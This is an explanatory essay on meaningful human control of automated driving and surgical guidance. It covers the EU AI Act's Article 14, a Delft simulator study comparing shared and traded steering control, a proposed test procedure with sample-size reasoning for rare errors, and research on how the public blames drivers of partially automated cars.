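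Deciding whose reasons count is harder. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can respond perfectly to someone's immediate reasons but not to more distant ones. For example, a driver who is late for work may push past a cyclist with 50 centimetres to spare. A steering wheel that gives way responds to the driver's wish to get past, but not to the traffic rules or the driver's own wish to hurt nobody. A light steering wheel that the driver can always overrule is therefore not enough to meet the standard.

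Critics have called the concept of meaningful human control ill-defined and of little use to designers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues responded by deriving four properties that designers can work on.

1. The system has an explicit domain, which sets out where it can operate and also where it ought to. Lane keeping may work technically on a road full of cyclists, but the designer may decide that it should not be active there.
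2. The people and the software have compatible pictures of the task, of who is doing what, and of each other's limits. A driver who thinks the car has detected the cyclist when it has not lacks such a picture.
3. The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Links connect the system's actions to human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system knows that they are responsible for it (the forward link), and an investigator can find the decisions that led to a given outcome (the backward link).

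For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver who may steer at any time, but needs two seconds to react when only one is available, has authority without the matching ability. A reviewer can check the first and fourth properties largely from documents and logs, but checking the other two requires watching people use the machine.

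### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this standard a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do so must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
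- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

For a steering system, the last item requires more than an off switch, because a wheel that suddenly goes slack in a bend does not leave the car in a safe state. The second item is the hardest to enforce, because a surgeon may know about automation bias and still follow a guiding force that has been right many times before. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the act focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

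Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. The act classes AI systems as high-risk either because of their use, such as hiring or biometrics (Annex III), or because they belong to a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. Section B of Annex I covers products with their own approval rules, including cars and aircraft. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) also places motorcycles and agricultural vehicles there. Only a few provisions of the act apply to these products, and Article 14 is not among them in the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some of the provisions that do apply require the Commission to take the act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for these sectors, so Article 14 may still influence future cars.

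A surgical robot is more likely to fall under the requirements for high-risk systems, because they apply to products in Section A, where the original act listed medical devices. The Commission may still limit particular requirements if the product's own law already gives equal protection. Under the 2026 amendments, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience is not a safety component. But this exclusion does not cover a system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules just by calling a guiding force user assistance. The exclusion probably wouldn't cover a force that could push a scalpel the wrong way.

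These duties are not yet in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay partly to late technical standards. Article 14 itself sets no reaction time, no miss rate and nothing like the 50-newton limit in the UN steering rules, so until the standards exist, a designer has to decide what counts as effective oversight and how to test it.

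### Overtaking with a silent failure

Researchers at Delft have tried to measure meaningful human control while people drive. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The participants drove along 1.4 km of a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no pedals. The other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so they repeatedly had to overtake in the opposite lane, facing oncoming vehicles.

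Each person drove once without help and then eight times with automation. Four of the automated drives used haptic shared control and four used traded control, in random order. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and gradually resumed once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. Under shared control, the driver and the automation could both steer throughout. Neither arrangement included warnings.

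In every automated drive, the system's path led toward a collision with a motorcyclist, as if the software had not detected the motorcycle. The motorcycle's position in traffic varied between drives. The experimenters had told the drivers that the system was still in development and could make errors leading to collisions, and that they had to intervene if it behaved unsafely.

The table shows how traded control differed from sharing, in standard deviations of each measure.

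| Measure | Traded control compared with sharing | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 longer | Yes |
| Peak steering torque | 0.57 higher | Yes |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 shorter | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 fewer | Yes |
| Average conflict | 0.10 lower | No |
| Steering reversals | No difference | No |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | 0.10 lower | No |
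| Deviation from the system's path | 0.10 lower | No |

Drivers who shared control reacted faster, needed less force and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. George and colleagues had also expected sharing control to reduce conflict, but found no evidence that it did.

The difference in reaction time is large, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Reaction time was measured up to the moment the driver took authority from the automation under traded control, and up to the moment the driver's torque began to conflict with the motor's under shared control. A driver who is already holding the wheel firmly can start a conflict without having noticed the motorcyclist. The count of takeovers has a similar problem, because every new conflict under shared control counted as a takeover. Time to collision is defined the same way in both arrangements, so it is the fairest comparison.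 It also favours shared control, but by less, and a p-value of 0.03 is not strong evidence when there are eight comparisons.

After each automated drive, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle", were based on the four properties, and the other two were about safety and trust. An exploratory analysis suggested that with sharing, drivers felt more in control, safer and more trusting, and felt that they understood the car better and worked with it more.

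Drivers who had more conflict with the system agreed less with the statement that the car understood their intentions (p = 0.001). The data confirmed only this one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings. But the car followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver, so it did not understand anyone's intentions. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning can make drivers feel understood even without such adaptation. A manufacturer could therefore earn a good rating on this question by making the wheel gentler, while the software still fails to detect motorcycles.

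### Slower reactions and a stronger feeling of control

George and colleagues found that slower reactions were associated with higher ratings for sufficient control (p = 0.014). They had expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control.

Complacency is one possible reason, since drivers who feel in control may watch less carefully. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers felt more in control and reacted faster with sharing. But this does not rule out complacency, because sharing could improve both on average even if the more confident drivers within each arrangement still reacted later.

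They also suggest that early reactions need only small corrections, which drivers may hardly feel are their own doing. A driver who reacts late has to turn the wheel further, and may feel more strongly that they saved the situation. The drivers gave their ratings after the drive, when they knew how it had ended.

The statistical model suggests another explanation. It estimated the effect of reaction time while holding the other measures constant, including time to collision and peak torque, so it compared drivers who reacted at different times but came equally close to the motorcyclist. A driver who reacts later and still keeps the same margin may have steered more skilfully, and would have some reason to feel in control.

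The result could also be due to chance. If none of the 15 predicted links existed, about half of such studies would still find at least one at the 5% significance level, assuming independent tests. Correcting for 15 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003. The link between conflict and feeling understood meets that threshold, but this one does not.

The finding does not show that feeling in control makes people slow, but it is evidence against using a questionnaire as proof of oversight. The ratings of control also had no detectable link with how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. A manufacturer who reported only that drivers felt in control would have left out the danger to the motorcyclist. George and colleagues state that feeling in control does not demonstrate that a person has the ability or authority to influence the outcome.

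Questionnaires are still useful for things that only the operator can report. The forward link requires people to know that they are responsible, and the drivers rated their responsibility highly under both arrangements. In written comments, one driver reported feeling less responsible when the shared wheel forced the car into certain moves, and another when traded control left them with nothing to do. The comments are suggestions for a designer rather than firm findings, since two researchers who sorted them independently at first agreed on only 38 of 57 factors.

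The sample was small and consisted mostly of students and academics, many with little experience of automated cars. George and colleagues also acknowledge that people may take more risks in a simulator, that drivers could not brake, and that a single question cannot capture an idea as complex as responsibility. They tested simple versions of both arrangements, without adaptive paths or takeover requests, and present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as a general verdict on sharing and trading.

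The conclusions are also limited because every automated drive included a failure. Of the 192 failures, at most 24 could be a driver's first, and by the eighth drive a participant had good reason to look for a motorcycle.

### A test procedure

George and colleagues recommend starting with a situation in which the operator's reasons and the system's behaviour could conflict, then choosing questions and measures that fit it. The procedure below builds on this advice and draws on the earlier failure experiments. It belongs in a simulator or on a closed track with soft dummies, because it deliberately steers people toward hazards.

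1. Before the test, write down where the system should operate, which errors it could plausibly make, and which results would be unacceptable. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the limit after seeing the results.
2. Have each operator do the task without guidance, including some of the hazards that will appear later. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether an operator failed because of the guidance or would have failed anyway.
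3. Let the operators work with good guidance until it has become routine. Tell them only what a normal user would learn from the manual and the sales material. Leave them free to choose their speed and to do other things, as they would in real use, so that behavioural adaptation can appear.
4. Introduce a single unannounced error after a long period without any. Randomly assign each operator to one kind: guidance that disappears, is slightly off, leads toward a hazard, or pursues a goal the operator does not share. Later errors can show how people learn, but analyse the first one separately.
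5. Include hazards that the system detects and the operator has not seen. An operator who fights correct guidance as readily as wrong guidance is not exercising good judgement. George and colleagues did not test such cases and name them as a subject for future work.
6. Withdraw the guidance, once without notice and once with an announcement, and repeat the baseline task. An operator who copes after an announcement but not without one has kept the skill and lost the readiness.
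7. Repeat the test after several weeks of ordinary use, with new errors in new places. Include a comparison group that has worked without guidance during that time.

The last step is expensive, and de Winter and colleagues note that it is hard to arrange for one group to go without the automation for so long. A manufacturer with a fleet of test drivers can do this more easily than most university laboratories.

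No single measure is enough, because each can look good when the operator is not in control.

| Measure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors the operator fails to correct | Whether the power to overrule works in practice | A small test can easily miss a serious problem |
| Time from the start of the error to a deliberate response | How quickly the operator notices and acts | Stiff arms can look like a response |
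| Smallest distance or time to the hazard | Whether the response was sufficient | A lucky escape counts as a success |
| Peak force | Whether weaker users could do the same | Operators who never respond use little force |
| Conflict while the guidance is right | A poor reference or badly tuned force | It is also low when the operator has stopped paying attention |
| Correct guidance overruled | Whether the operator can tell good advice from bad | The operator may have had a good reason |
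| Awareness of the surroundings | Whether the operator knew about the hazard before the error | Questions can direct attention to the answer |
| Performance after withdrawal, compared with the baseline | Dependence on the guidance and loss of skill | Practice during the test can hide a loss |
| Speed, glances and other activities | Behavioural adaptation | People behave better when they know someone is watching |
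| Ratings of control and responsibility | What the operator believes | The belief may be wrong |

To measure awareness in a simulator, the experimenter can freeze the scene and ask the driver where the cyclist was and what the cyclist was about to do. On a test track, the experimenter has to ask while the person is driving, or track their eyes with a camera. The camera does not interrupt the task, but it records only where the person looked.

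Comparing how in control operators feel with how they behave can reveal more than either measure alone. An operator who feels in control and responds in time needs no attention. One who feels out of control but responds in time may need practice or a wheel that pushes less hard. Operators who feel fully in control but miss the error are the most worrying, because they have no reason to be more careful next time. A designer should count this group separately instead of reporting an average rating.

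### Why rare errors need many participants

Suppose 30 operators each meet one unexpected pull toward a hazard, and all of them correct it. This looks like a perfect result. But if each operator has a probability p of missing the error, the chance that all 30 catch it is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095.

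The true miss rate could therefore still be almost 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of operators approximates this upper bound. If one of the 30 misses the error, the bound rises to about 15%.

To judge whether 10% is acceptable, the designer also needs to know how often the error occurs. Suppose a fleet drives a billion kilometres a year and the guidance pulls toward a hazard once every 100,000 km, or 10,000 times a year. A miss rate of 9.5%, which a test with 30 perfect results cannot rule out, would leave 950 of those pulls uncorrected.

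Bringing the upper bound below 1% would take 299 operators who all catch the error, and bringing it below 0.1% would take 2,995. Comparing two designs also takes many people. If operators miss 5% of errors with one design and 10% with the other, the experimenter needs about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Showing 30 people ten errors each cannot replace testing 300 people. Participants expect more errors after the first, and each person's ten results are not independent. If one person in ten always missed a certain error and the others never did, repeating that error with the same participants would reveal nothing more about people outside the study.

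A designer who can't recruit hundreds of people can learn more from a small test by recording how much room each operator had left. If 30 drivers all avoid a dummy cyclist, but several of them by only 10 centimetres, the design has a problem that a count of collisions would not show. The margins can also give a rough estimate of the miss rate. If they average 1 metre with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres, a normal distribution would put about 0.6% of drivers at zero or less. This estimate may be far too low, because it depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, where the drivers who weren't looking would be.

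Small tests are better at rejecting a design than at approving one. If 8 of 30 drivers fail to correct a pull toward a cyclist, that is enough to show that the design must change. If all 30 succeed, the manufacturer can move on to a larger trial and later check records from cars on the road for errors that drivers missed.

### Who gets the blame

When an operator fails to correct an error, other people have to decide whether to blame the operator. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied how the public decides. They recruited 250 people with a driving licence for an online experiment and excluded 12 who failed attention checks.

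Each participant read one of five versions of a story about a driver named Robyn. Her car had driven itself without trouble for a long time when it encountered a situation it could not handle and prompted her to take over immediately. She failed to, and the car crashed. In one version, she had been paying full attention. In the others, she was distracted for a short or a long time, either intentionally (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or unintentionally (thinking about dinner or her holiday).

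The participants rated on 100-point scales how aware Robyn was, how able she was to take control, and how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were for the crash. They rated Robyn about 31 points less aware when she was distracted, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to take over.

Yet they held Robyn about 10 points more responsible when she was distracted, and so less able to prevent the crash, than when she was attentive. Whether she had picked up the distraction on purpose or her mind had wandered made no significant difference. In the statistical model, the manufacturer received about 56 points less responsibility than the driver, and the car about 65 less. They did not shift blame to the manufacturer or the car when Robyn was less able to prevent the crash.

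Many participants said the driver had chosen to use the car and should have known that she had to supervise it. A few mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react, and they tended to hold her less responsible. Beckers and colleagues had not told the participants how badly people supervise automation, so it is unclear whether knowing this would change their judgement.

The participants judged an imaginary crash, and most had little experience with such cars. Of the 250, 137 never drove with partial automation and 64 rarely did. The comparison of long and short distraction may also be unreliable, because even in the published description of the long daydream, Robyn is inattentive for only "a few seconds". Since Robyn's car was driving itself, the experiment did not test whether people would judge a driver with a guiding wheel differently. They might well be harsher on that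 driver, whose hands are already on the wheel.

Earlier studies reviewed by Beckers and colleagues found that people shift blame to the car or its manufacturer when the driver has no means of taking control. A steering wheel or override button can therefore shift blame to the operator even when there is too little time to use it, which breaks the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. Operators may not object, since drivers in the Delft simulator felt responsible under both arrangements after the experimenters told them they had to intervene.

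A manufacturer's test results could help investigators judge a crash more fairly. Suppose a driver hits a cyclist after the guidance makes an error. If 12 of 30 attentive drivers hit the obstacle when they met the same error in a test, the driver may have done nothing unusual, and the investigation should concentrate on the design. If all 30 avoided it, investigators have more reason to ask what the driver was doing. They need test results for the same version of the software, and a record from the car of which way the guidance was pulling, what the driver did and how much time there was to react.
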